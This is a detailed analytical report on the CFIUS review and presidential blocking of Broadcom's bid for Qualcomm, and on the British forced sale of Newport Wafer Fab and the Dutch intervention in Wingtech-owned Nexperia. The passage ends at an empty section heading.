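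Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm would have been the largest deal in the history of the technology industry, according to the AFP report *Broadcom moves back to the US* (2018). It was also the first deal with a non-Chinese buyer that a president had prohibited under Section 721, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts* (2018). Qualcomm's board had asked the government to investigate its bidder, whereas the boards of Aixtron and Lattice had wanted to sell and had argued their buyers' case in Washington.

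| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2, 2017 | Broadcom announced that it would move its legal home to the United States |
| November 6 | Broadcom offered $70 a share for Qualcomm |
| December | Broadcom nominated candidates for all 11 seats on Qualcomm's board |
| January 29, 2018 | Qualcomm confidentially asked CFIUS to review the proxy contest |
| February 5 | Broadcom raised its offer to $82 a share |
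| February 13 | Broadcom reduced its slate to six candidates, still a majority |
| March 4 | The Treasury filed its own notice, and CFIUS delayed the vote by 30 days |
| March 5 | The Treasury set out its concerns in a letter to both companies |
| March 6 | Qualcomm opened and adjourned its meeting; Broadcom applied to a Singapore court to approve its move |
| March 11 | CFIUS told Broadcom that it had broken the interim order three times |
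| March 12 | Trump prohibited the takeover and disqualified 15 board candidates |
| March 14 | Broadcom withdrew its offer and its candidates |
| April 4 | Broadcom became a Delaware corporation |

### From an offer to a proxy contest

Broadcom (2017) first offered cash and stock for Qualcomm, a bid that Reuters valued at $103 billion in Fortune's *Qualcomm and Broadcom Are Poised for a Bitter Battle in 2018* (2017). Qualcomm's board unanimously rejected it as far too low. Broadcom and Silver Lake Partners, a private equity firm that had promised $5 billion of financing, then picked candidates to replace the entire board.

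Qualcomm's board again rejected Broadcom when it improved its offer in February. The board objected to the price and to the risk of the deal failing (Qualcomm, 2018). Regulators can take a year or more to review a large merger, during which the target may lose customers and staff, and the board thought Broadcom had promised too little protection against that. Broadcom later cut the offer to $79 a share, or about $117 billion.

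Broadcom cut its slate of nominees for Qualcomm's board from 11 to six, still enough for a majority of the 11 seats (Broadcom, 2018). This let shareholders accept its offer without replacing every sitting director. Broadcom had already filed a draft merger agreement with US securities regulators on February 9, so a new majority would have had a document ready to approve.

### Qualcomm reports its own bidder

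On January 29 Qualcomm filed a notice with CFIUS on its own. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Letter From Treasury Department To Broadcom And Qualcomm Regarding CFIUS* (2018), Qualcomm asked for a review of Broadcom's effort to collect proxies for a majority of the board. Qualcomm did not announce the filing, but it was already telling shareholders publicly, in a January letter urging them to keep the existing directors, that the bid carried "significant regulatory and national security risks" and would need approval in more than a dozen jurisdictions (Qualcomm, 2018).

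Broadcom (2018) said it learned of the notice only on the night of March 4, and called the notice "a blatant, desperate act" to protect Qualcomm's directors. Qualcomm had not mentioned it when the two companies met on February 14 and 23. Qualcomm (2018) replied that Broadcom could not have been surprised, because it had been dealing with CFIUS for weeks. The Treasury's letter supports Qualcomm on that point, since it lists letters that Broadcom sent to CFIUS on February 21 and March 2. Broadcom therefore knew about the inquiry by February 21, but may not have known that Qualcomm had requested it.

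Some of Qualcomm's shareholders sued after the share price fell. In a complaint available from the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check (2026), they accused Qualcomm's executives of filing in secret to thwart the bid and keep their jobs. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the case in 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Gets Investor Broadcom Suit Dismissed* (2020) reports that the judge thought the investors had adequately alleged that Qualcomm's silence was misleading, but not that the company intended to deceive them or that the silence caused their losses.

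A second judge rejected the amended complaint on all three points, and a federal appeals court agreed. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Class Action Against Qualcomm* (2022) gives the court's reasons, though the firm represented Qualcomm. The court noted that Qualcomm had openly opposed the deal and warned about regulators from the start, and that the press had reported the CFIUS review before the shares fell.

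A board can therefore negotiate with a bidder while confidentially asking CFIUS to review the bid. The ruling relied heavily on Qualcomm's public warnings, so it gives less protection to a board that files secretly after telling shareholders that a deal faces little regulatory risk.

### The order that stopped the vote

Members of Congress also pressed for a review. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom/Qualcomm Fight* (2018) mentions letters to Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin from Senator John Cornyn on February 26 and from Representative Mike Gallagher and colleagues on March 1. Both letters concerned 5G, the fifth-generation mobile networks that operators were beginning to build.

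The vote was due on Tuesday, March 6. On the Sunday before it, the Treasury filed an agency notice that widened the review from the proxy contest to the whole takeover. Mnuchin signed CFIUS's *Interim Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Qualcomm, Inc. by Broadcom Limited* (2018) the same day. It had three main provisions:

- Qualcomm had to delay its shareholder meeting by 30 days and could not count any votes for directors in the meantime.
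- Qualcomm could not accept a merger agreement with Broadcom, or take any step towards accepting one.
- Broadcom had to give CFIUS five business days' notice before taking any action towards moving its legal home to the United States.

CFIUS amended the order on March 5 so that Qualcomm would open the meeting on the planned day and adjourn it at once.

The election would have given Broadcom's candidates a majority on the board of Qualcomm, which had classified defense contracts. Long before any merger closed, they could have changed Qualcomm's research budget or shared its plans with Broadcom. Freshfields questioned why CFIUS needed to stall the vote, since the merger would still have needed regulators' approval and the president can undo a deal even after it closes. But reversing the merger would not have taken back what Broadcom had learned. Broadcom also expected to be a US company by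 the time the merger closed, and argued that CFIUS would then have no jurisdiction over it.

### What the Treasury feared

Aimen Mir, the Treasury official who oversaw investment security, explained the order in the March 5 letter, which Qualcomm made public the next day. He wrote that CFIUS's concerns were "in significant part" classified. The ones he could describe related to Broadcom's plans for Qualcomm and its relationships with foreign third parties.

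Most of the letter is about research. Qualcomm typically spent more on research and development than any semiconductor company except Intel, and Mir credited this spending for Qualcomm's lead in 5G. He expected Broadcom to run Qualcomm like a private equity firm, cutting long-term research to increase short-term profit. Broadcom had lined up $106 billion of debt for the purchase, which would have been the largest corporate acquisition loan on record. At an illustrative interest rate of 4 percent, the debt would cost about $4.2 billion a year, more than the $3 billion a year that Broadcom planned to spend on research and engineering. A company short of cash to pay its lenders may be tempted to cut research, because it can do so without losing sales for years.

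As further evidence, Mir wrote that Broadcom had reduced research after earlier acquisitions and, citing press reports, that it had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over a dozen years. The ratio is weak evidence, because a company that grows by buying others will have a high ratio even if it funds research generously. Research reductions at the companies Broadcom bought are more relevant, but Mir gave no figures for them.

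His other worry was Qualcomm's patent licensing, which paid for much of its research. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had called the licensing model "broken" and said he would reset it, without explaining how. If Broadcom had charged phone makers less, Qualcomm would have had less money for research.

Tan answered in a letter to Congress on March 9 (Broadcom, 2018). He wrote that Broadcom had a record of investing in the core businesses it bought, and that at Qualcomm the core business would be 5G. He promised a $1.5 billion fund to train American radio engineers and said Broadcom would not sell critical national security assets to foreign companies. He also called Qualcomm's licensing practices "predatory and anticompetitive" and denied that it needed them to fund its research. But he did not commit to a minimum research budget at Qualcomm. The training fund could not replace one,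 since the engineers it trained might work anywhere.

Mir then turned to competition from China. Phones and networks from different manufacturers work together because they follow common standards, which engineers from competing companies negotiate in international bodies. A company whose patented inventions become part of a standard can collect royalties from others that use it. Mir noted that Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, owned about 10 percent of the essential 5G patents and was spending more on research. He expected Chinese companies to compete hard for Qualcomm's place if it grew weaker, and he thought Chinese dominance in 5G would substantially harm US security.

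This harm would have occurred only if Broadcom cut research, the cuts reduced Qualcomm's influence on the standards, and Chinese companies filled the gap. Other companies might have filled it instead. In a post defending Trump's decision, the Federalist Society (2018), a conservative legal organization, named Nokia of Finland alongside Huawei as a possible winner. A stronger Nokia would have been a commercial loss for the United States but hardly a comparable security problem.

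Mir's concern about military supply was more conventional. Qualcomm held a facility security clearance and classified contracts for which the Defense Department had no other supplier, and Mir feared that a new owner might limit or stop that supply. CFIUS could have asked Broadcom to accept conditions, which might have addressed this concern. The Federalist Society recalls that in 2006 President George W. Bush let the French company Alcatel buy the American telephone equipment maker Lucent on condition that Alcatel accept limits on its access to sensitive work at Bell Labs, Lucent's research division. The research problem would have been much harder to solve with conditions, because the government would have had to set a private company's research budget and check for years that the money was well spent.

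The letter does not name the foreign third parties. Kirkland & Ellis thought the concern was agreements with Chinese companies to develop technology, apparently unrelated to the Qualcomm bid. Freshfields guessed Huawei, but noted that Qualcomm did business with it too. The Federalist Society pointed to Silver Lake, which had often worked with Chinese money. None of them had access to the classified evidence.

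In public, the government mainly argued that a buyer from a friendly country would weaken a leading American company. Even the Heritage Foundation's *The CFIUS Must Review Any Broadcom–Qualcomm Deal* (2018), which called for an investigation, described Singapore as a "critical and highly valued" security partner. If the classified evidence showed that a Chinese company could influence Broadcom, the case was more like Lattice than it looked, and the research argument may have been secondary. Outsiders cannot tell how much each concern mattered.

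### Was weakened research a foreign threat?

Freshfields pointed out that CFIUS would have had no power to stop a US private equity firm from loading Qualcomm with the same debt and changing its licensing in the same way. Freshfields thought the Federal Trade Commission, the competition regulator already investigating the bid, was better placed to judge whether the merger would reduce innovation.

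This is a good objection to the policy but a weaker one to its legality. Section 721 requires a foreign buyer and credible evidence that the buyer might do harm, but it doesn't require that only a foreigner could cause that harm.

The research argument fits less well with CFIUS's own method, which includes intent in its definition of threat. An owner who cuts research to repay a loan does not intend to harm the country. Under Mir's letter, the intent of someone acting through the buyer also counts. A Chinese partner using Broadcom to obtain technology or influence would fit the definition far better, which is a reason to suspect that the unnamed third parties mattered more than the length of the public argument about research suggests. If the research argument was enough by itself, CFIUS could apply it to almost any indebted foreign buyer of a leading technology company.

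### Broadcom's race to become American

Tan told Congress that Broadcom was "an American company in all respects but its legal domicile". He wrote that 90 percent of its shareholders and more than half of its workforce were in the United States, that nearly all its directors were US citizens, and that it was run from San Jose, California.

This argument had more legal force than Broadcom claimed in public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2012), a company organized abroad was not a foreign entity if it demonstrated that US nationals ultimately owned most of its equity. Tan's 90 percent figure does not quite establish that, because an investment fund in New York may hold shares for foreign clients. Broadcom would have had to trace its owners further. It also weakened its position by saying on March 5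 that the takeover would not be a covered transaction once Broadcom had moved to the United States, which came close to conceding that it was one until then.

Tan had announced the planned move to the United States beside Trump in the Oval Office, four days before making his first offer for Qualcomm. At the time, Broadcom needed CFIUS clearance for its $5.5 billion purchase of Brocade, an American maker of network equipment. In a statement carried by StorageNewsletter's *Broadcom Redomiciliation in USA* (2018), Broadcom said it had agreed with CFIUS to move as part of that clearance. CFIUS had therefore wanted Broadcom to become American, and four months after Tan's announcement it ordered the company to give notice before doing so.

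Broadcom had expected to complete the move by May 6. After the interim order, it brought the date forward to April 3, according to Tech Monitor (2018). The 30-day delay had moved Qualcomm's vote to April 5, so Broadcom would have become a US company two days before shareholders chose the board.

Mir wrote again on March 11. His letter, attached to Qualcomm's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing with US securities regulators, describes three steps that Broadcom took without giving the required notice:

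- On March 6 it applied to a Singapore court to approve the move, three hours after asking CFIUS for an emergency waiver. CFIUS had told Broadcom that it was still considering the request.
- On March 9 it took part in a hearing at that court, although CFIUS had warned it the day before that this would break the order.
- Also on March 9, it filed the final documents for its own shareholders' vote on the move and sent them out.

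Broadcom said it had complied fully because it had discussed the move publicly since November and had told CFIUS about it directly (Computerworld New Zealand, *US says Broadcom review confirms security concerns*, 2018). This defence is not convincing, because the order required notice before each action, and a general announcement four months earlier could not serve that purpose. CFIUS had also told Broadcom in writing, before the hearing, how it interpreted the order.

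Obeying would have delayed Broadcom by about a week. That would probably have moved the completion date past April 5, and Qualcomm's shareholders would have voted while Broadcom was still a Singapore company. This may explain why Broadcom took the risk. Mir saw the hurry as an attempt to shorten the investigation. He wrote that the inquiry had so far confirmed CFIUS's concerns, gave Broadcom until noon the next day to supply more information, and warned that the case might go to the president.

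### Would the move have ended the review?

Accounts differ on whether Broadcom could have avoided Trump's order by completing its move to the United States first. AFP reported that Trump could not have issued the order after the move. Freshfields broadly agreed that the takeover would have become a domestic deal. Kirkland & Ellis was less sure, because CFIUS considers who owns and influences a company as well as where it is organized.

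The Federalist Society maintained that a change of domicile does not necessarily end a review already under way. It asked whether Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer, could incorporate in the United States and then make a hostile bid for the American missile maker Raytheon without scrutiny. Norinco could not, because the Chinese state would still control it after the move, so it would remain a foreign person under the ordinary definition. The comparison does not settle Broadcom's case, because Broadcom had widely spread shareholders, mostly in the United States, and no known foreign owner in control.

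CFIUS could also have relied on its regulations, which tell it to disregard any "transaction or other device" whose purpose is to avoid Section 721. It would have been hard to apply that rule to the original plan, because Broadcom announced it before the bid and CFIUS had accepted it as part of the Brocade clearance. The accelerated timetable looked much more like avoidance. Trump blocked the bid before anyone had to resolve the question.

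### The president's order

CFIUS had arranged to meet Broadcom's senior executives on March 12. Trump issued his order that day, 42 days after Qualcomm's notice and eight days after the Treasury's. The Lattice case had taken about nine months.

The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (2018) prohibited the takeover and any substantially equivalent deal. It also disqualified all 15 potential candidates listed on Broadcom's February 20 proxy card and barred Qualcomm from accepting votes for them. Broadcom was seeking only six seats by then, and Trump did not explain why he disqualified all 15.

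A ban on the merger alone would have left Broadcom's candidates on the ballot. If they had won, Broadcom would have had a friendly majority on Qualcomm's board without owning the company. Disqualifying them prevented that. It also meant the government no longer needed to delay the election, so Trump told Qualcomm to hold its meeting as soon as the legal notice period allowed. Qualcomm set the date for March 23 (Qualcomm, 2018).

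In the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision* (2018), Mnuchin said the decision rested on the facts of "this particular transaction only" and made no other statement about Broadcom or its employees. Broadcom had courted Trump, and Lattice and Canyon Bridge had hoped to persuade him, but none of them succeeded. Harry Broadman, who had served on CFIUS in the early 1990s, told Tech Monitor that in national security cases "charm will get you only so far".

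### Did CFIUS exceed its authority?

Kirkland & Ellis saw a "colorable argument" (a legally plausible one) that CFIUS had exceeded its powers. Broadcom and Qualcomm had not agreed on a transaction when CFIUS stepped in, and Broadcom was only asking shareholders for their votes.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) expressly counted "the acquisition of proxies" as a transaction, and the current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.249* (2025), does the same. The law also covered deals that were only proposed. CFIUS's reading, that winning the election would give Broadcom control, was the more natural one because Broadcom had nominated its candidates so that they would approve its merger agreement. Broadcom might have replied that the candidates were independent and would owe their duties to Qualcomm's shareholders.

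CFIUS's power to postpone the vote was less secure. Its interim order relied on its general authority to investigate deals and impose conditions that reduce risk. Congress wrote an express power to suspend transactions into the law that August. Lawmakers may have wanted to confirm a power CFIUS already had, or to supply one it lacked.

Broadcom chose not to sue, so no court decided the matter. The statute shields the president's decision from judicial review, although the Federalist Society notes that companies can challenge the process CFIUS followed. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that Obama had ordered to sell its American wind farm projects. The court held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond. This may be why Mir explained so much in his letters and repeatedly invited Broadcom to reply,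 though Broadcom could still have complained that it had very little time to do so. On March 14, Broadcom (2018) said it was disappointed and would comply.

### Broadcom as a US company

Broadcom went ahead with its move to the United States. On March 23, the day of Qualcomm's postponed meeting, Broadcom's shareholders approved the move with more than 99 percent of the votes cast, according to Broadcom (2018). The Singapore High Court confirmed the plan on April 2. Two days later, shareholders exchanged their shares one for one for stock in a new Delaware parent company, Broadcom Inc. (Broadcom, 2018). San Jose became its only headquarters. Broadcom expected no effect on its staff or daily operations, which supports Tan's claim that the company had already been American in most practical respects. Trump's ban on buying Qualcomm contained no exception for a buyer that later changed its domicile.

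Broadcom kept making large acquisitions but turned to software. It bought CA Technologies for about $19 billion in 2018 and Symantec's corporate security business for $10.7 billion in 2019. In 2023 it completed its purchase of VMware, announced at $61 billion. All three businesses were American, and no president intervened. For a company with mostly American shareholders, moving to the United States can therefore remove the Section 721 obstacle, but completing the move before making a bid is much safer.

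## Newport Wafer Fab and Nexperia: acting after the buyer is in control

Britain and the Netherlands each acted against Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, after it had gained control of the chip business that worried them. Wingtech had owned the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia since 2018, and Nexperia took over a chip factory in Wales in 2021. In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia to sell the factory, and an American company bought it almost 16 months later. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia itself. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers searched for replacement chips, and the company split into two halves that were still fighting in court in November 2026.

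### How Nexperia took over the Welsh factory

Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest chip factory, employed more than 500 people and mainly supplied the car industry. Nexperia grew out of the Dutch electronics company Philips and ships more than 100 billion diodes, transistors and other basic components a year. Techzine's *Nexperia lawyers up to fight UK’s ban on fab acquisition* explains that although Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, its trouble in Britain came from its Chinese parent.

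In March 2021 Nexperia acquired 14 percent of Newport Wafer Fab and put two directors on its board, according to Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition*. On July 5 it bought the remaining 86 percent. South China Morning Post's *UK blocks Chinese-led buyout* puts the price at about £63 million. The NSI Act took full effect six months later, so Nexperia did not need approval under it. Morrison Foerster thinks ministers could probably have intervened at once under the Enterprise Act 2002, which was also in force when Canyon Bridge bought Imagination.

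### Two reviews that settled little

Nexperia later argued that the government had already cleared the deal twice. On July 22, 2021, Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, wrote to parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee that the government had "considered this issue thoroughly", according to Linklaters' *Newport Wafer Fab*. Prime Minister Boris Johnson had asked his national security adviser, Stephen Lovegrove, to look at the purchase. That December the committee was still asking Lovegrove about his progress. In March 2022 he concluded that the government did not have strong enough security grounds to block the deal, because the factory's technology was outdated.

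In its report on the takeover, the committee said it had been forced to conclude that a review had "not, in fact, been started". When newspapers reported in April 2022 that the government would let the deal stand, a spokesman answered that "no decisions have been made", according to The Star's *UK orders full national security review for Chinese takeover of semiconductor maker* (2022). Neither review counted as a decision under the NSI Act, so Nexperia had political reassurance but no formal clearance.

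On April 19, nine members of Congress urged President Joe Biden to use every available tool against the deal, including diplomacy with London. They also raised the possibility of reconsidering Britain's place among the countries whose investors are exempt from some CFIUS rules. Kwarteng called in the deal five weeks later. The American letter may have influenced him, but British members of parliament had been asking for a review since the previous July, and his power to call in the deal was about six weeks from expiring.

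This was the first time the government had publicly used the Act's power to review earlier deals. The review lasted almost six months, because the government extended it once and Nexperia agreed to further extensions. Three prime ministers and three business secretaries held office during that time.

### The risks in the final order

Grant Shapps, by then business secretary, made the final order on November 16, 2022. It required Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory, which would have returned its stake to the original 14 percent. The UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) gives two risks in a few lines.

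The first concerned a "potential reintroduction of compound semiconductor activities" at Newport. Compound semiconductors are the materials that Aixtron's machines deposit, and they are used in electric vehicles and military radar. Shapps was worried about the technology and know-how that might result if the factory resumed this work, and that the work could undermine British capabilities. His concern was with what the factory might do later under Nexperia's ownership, which helps reconcile the order with Lovegrove's conclusion eight months earlier, based on the factory's existing technology.

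The second risk came from the factory's location in South Wales, which has a cluster of companies that specialize in compound semiconductors. The government thought the site could give its owner access to the cluster's expertise, and that links between the factory and the cluster might keep those companies from working on future national security projects. This could happen even if no secrets leaked, because a defense customer might avoid placing sensitive work with companies that had close ties to a Chinese-owned neighbor.

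Shapps also seems to have had a commercial concern. Morrison Foerster notes that he told parliament he disliked that the factory had been reduced to an in-house supplier for Nexperia. The published order does not mention this concern.

### Nexperia's rejected offer and its court case

Nexperia (2022) called the order disproportionate and said the government had ignored its proposals. It had offered to stay out of the compound semiconductor work that worried ministers, and to give the government direct control and participation in managing the factory. It complained that officials had never visited Newport and that none of the three business secretaries had responded to its requests for talks. It also said it had rescued a company close to collapse, repaid its taxpayer loans and agreed to spend more than £80 million on equipment.

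The offer addressed the first risk in principle, but officials would have had to keep checking that Nexperia was honouring its promise for as long as it owned the site. The second risk was harder to remove with conditions, because a Chinese-owned company would still have been operating beside the cluster. These are plausible reasons for preferring a sale, but the government did not give them in its notice. That omission is a weakness, because the Act allows only orders that a minister reasonably considers necessary and proportionate.

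A member of parliament asked whether Shapps had considered evidence that the British and Welsh governments knew of the purchase in advance and had not objected. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the government said that the Act had not been in force in 2021 and that Shapps had decided on the facts and evidence before him. The buyer therefore could not rely on earlier official silence, even though it had invested in the meantime.

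Nexperia asked the High Court for judicial review in early 2023. The court could consider whether the government had acted illegally, irrationally or by an unfair procedure, but not whether its security judgment was right. Lawyers told ION Analytics that some hearings might be closed because of sensitive evidence. Another government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Newport Wafer Fab* (2023) shows that the case was still pending that September.

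Nexperia had not won a ruling by July 2025. CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime* counts only one earlier judgment on an order under the Act, and it concerned a different investor, LetterOne. Wingtech had not brought an international arbitration claim against Britain by then either. According to IISD's *The United Kingdom faces its First ISDS Arbitration* (2026), no foreign investor had done so until August 2025, when one brought a claim over a coal mine.

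The High Court's July 2025 judgment on FTDI suggests Nexperia would have struggled in court. Chinese funds had bought FTDI, a British chip company, in December 2021, also before the Act took full effect. Ministers used the look-back power again, calling the deal in almost two years later, and in November 2024 they ordered the funds to sell their 80.2 percent stake. The court upheld that order, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government's FDI decisions*.

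### The conditional sale to Vishay

Nexperia had warned that a forced sale would ruin the factory, arguing that an independent Newport would have a single customer and lose £170 million (Clarke, *Nexperia argues forced sale would close Newport fab*). In 2023 Nexperia announced at least 100 job cuts there, which it blamed on the sale order and a weak chip market, Evertiq reported.

The forecast of ruin assumed that the factory would have to operate on its own, but in November 2023 the American chipmaker Vishay agreed to buy the whole site for $177 million in cash. Nexperia (2023) called the sale the most viable option because Vishay had its own customers for the factory's products, but promised to keep challenging the order.

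The price in the forced sale roughly equaled the £63 million Nexperia had paid plus the £80 million it had agreed to invest. Nexperia therefore probably recovered most of its capital, though not necessarily the losses it had covered while running the site.

British ministers also reviewed the American buyer, Vishay. The UK government's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024) cleared the sale of the holding company, Neptune 6, to Vishay's subsidiary Siliconix on one condition. Vishay must inform the government before completing any agreement that lets a third party use any part of the site, whether by sale, transfer, lease or license. The stated reason was that sensitive information about compound semiconductors might reach others. The sale closed on March 6, 2024, according to Nexperia (2024).

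Semiconductor Today reported that Vishay planned to develop and produce compound semiconductors, including gallium nitride, at Newport. Shapps's expectation that the factory might return to this work was therefore reasonable. But Vishay's plan does not show that Nexperia would have done this work, particularly after offering not to.

### An emergency law for an owner already in place

The Dutch government faced a larger version of the same problem. It could no longer block the purchase of Nexperia, because Wingtech had owned the whole company for years. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

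Court papers made public in October 2025 describe months of conflict inside Nexperia and concern outside it. According to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials told the Dutch in June that the company might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed in his post. The Dutch government had to consider both the risk that Zhang would move technology to China and the risk that American restrictions would damage Nexperia if he stayed.

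On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the 1952 Goods Availability Act. The order aimed to stop Nexperia from transferring components, knowledge and capital to China, according to *Nexperia*, an account by the Dutch law firm AMS Advocaten. The government said it feared losing technological capabilities vital to Dutch and European economic security.

The Dutch state did not become Nexperia's owner, though news reports often described the intervention as a seizure of the company. A court ordered the most far-reaching measures.

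### The court takes away the owner's votes

At almost the same time as the minister acted, some of Zhang's fellow directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run. The chamber can order an investigation of a company and impose temporary measures while the case continues. If the investigators' report shows mismanagement, the chamber can impose permanent measures.

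The directors asked the chamber to suspend Zhang, appoint an independent director and place Wingtech's shares with a trustee. The judges agreed within hours, on October 1, without hearing Wingtech. After an emergency hearing on October 7, the chamber found "valid reasons to doubt sound management" (as quoted in Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked*, 2025). Zhang remained suspended.

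The court transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes. The court left it one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that the court acted independently of the minister. Wingtech disagreed, and in an appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court on November 26 it objected to the state's role in the case and to the judges ruling without first hearing its side, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*.

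On November 19, after talks with Chinese officials, the minister suspended his order. Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. But he could not offer China what Wingtech most wanted, because he had no power to lift the court's separate measures. Zhang stayed suspended, and Wingtech did not get its votes back.

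### China's export ban and the shortage of car chips

Nexperia built circuits on wafers in Europe, then cut up the wafers and packaged the individual chips in China. About 70 percent of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, the head of its Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

After the Dutch intervention, China barred Nexperia from exporting chips made at its Chinese sites, a ban that The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* describes as retaliation. The ban gave China great leverage over Nexperia, even though the company's chips are neither rare nor advanced. A missing chip can hold up a finished car even if it costs very little. A car contains many such chips, in the headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes for example, and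 carmakers scrambled to find other suppliers, as ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reported.

The two halves of Nexperia then stopped working together. According to SemiMedia, Wingtech says the Dutch managers halted wafer deliveries to the Chinese business on October 26. Nexperia's managers in Europe accuse the Chinese side of refusing to accept wafers. Both accounts could be true of different weeks. Either way, the European factories that make the wafers and the Dongguan plant that packages them could no longer rely on each other, so the shortage could outlast the dispute between the two governments.

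Each side began to replace what the other had supplied. Nexperia added packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers, while the Chinese business looked for local wafers. The Chinese business's top executive said at a product launch in Shanghai that it had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers by August 2026, less than 11 months after the cutoff. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reports this as a triumph. Nexperia also alleges in a later lawsuit that the Chinese side has built its own supply chain.

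### The investigation ordered in February 2026

On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its temporary measures in place. The ruling, summarized in Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, contains the clearest public account of what may have gone wrong under Zhang:

- The company had handled a conflict of interest without due care.
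- There were signs that Zhang had changed its strategy without internal consultation, under the threat of coming sanctions.
- Nexperia had stopped keeping to agreements with the Dutch economy ministry.
- Zhang's side had restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal.

These were reasons for doubt, not final findings of mismanagement. The court said it would appoint two investigators and that such inquiries often take more than six months. It also said the minister's order had played no role in its decision, although its concerns included the broken agreements with the ministry. The order and the court case were legally separate but dealt with much of the same conduct.

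The court also kept Wingtech from control because Nexperia needed calm to repair its production chain, and decisive managers who were not involved in the dispute with its shareholder. Wingtech blamed the court's measures for causing the split, but by February the court saw the split as a reason to continue them.

### Rival orders from Dutch and Chinese courts

In May 2026 Wingtech sued in China for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion. Wingtech relied on a Chinese law against foreign sanctions and argued that the Dutch order and court rulings discriminated against a Chinese company, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership invoking China's anti-sanctions law* (2026). It wanted the defendants to reverse the Dutch measures or hand over all of Nexperia free of charge.

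In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, ITEC. It also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). The case had not yet gone to trial. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. The claim is believable because Nexperia had already lost control of its Chinese factories.

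Nexperia opened its own case in Amsterdam in early November. It is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two Chinese Nexperia companies, and accuses them of setting up a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejected the allegations and said it had not been formally served (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A Dutch court separately granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

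The Enterprise Chamber went further on November 11. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) draws on statements and stock exchange filings from both sides to describe its ruling:

- Wingtech must withdraw two claims in Dongguan within seven days. One demands an end to the Dutch investigation, and the other demands all the shares in Nexperia if the investigation continues.
- It may not use a November 2 ruling from Dongguan to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property.
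- It may not obstruct Nexperia's partnerships, financing or expansion.
- It must let the court-appointed officials approach possible investors, and needs their written consent to speak to those investors itself.

Most of these duties carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. According to Nexperia, the court called Wingtech's conduct an "abuse of law". Wingtech said on November 16 that it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China. It also warned, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders could be liable under Chinese law. The Dutch court can authorize a search for new shareholders, but investors with business in China would have to take that threat seriously because the court cannot protect them in Dongguan.

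The officials' plans for those shareholders are in dispute. Wingtech says they proposed a structure called "Two Circles", in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of everything else, leaving Wingtech with a minority stake. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership and are not preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. They also say that export controls in several countries could endanger Nexperia's ability to operate if Wingtech regained control. Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, told Reuters that week that the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

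In October 2025, Wingtech also gave the Dutch state notice of a dispute, which opened a six-month period for settlement before it could turn to international arbitration. It puts its damages at more than $8 billion, which is probably an opening position. Legal experts doubt that it could recover the full sum, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*.

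### What acting late cost

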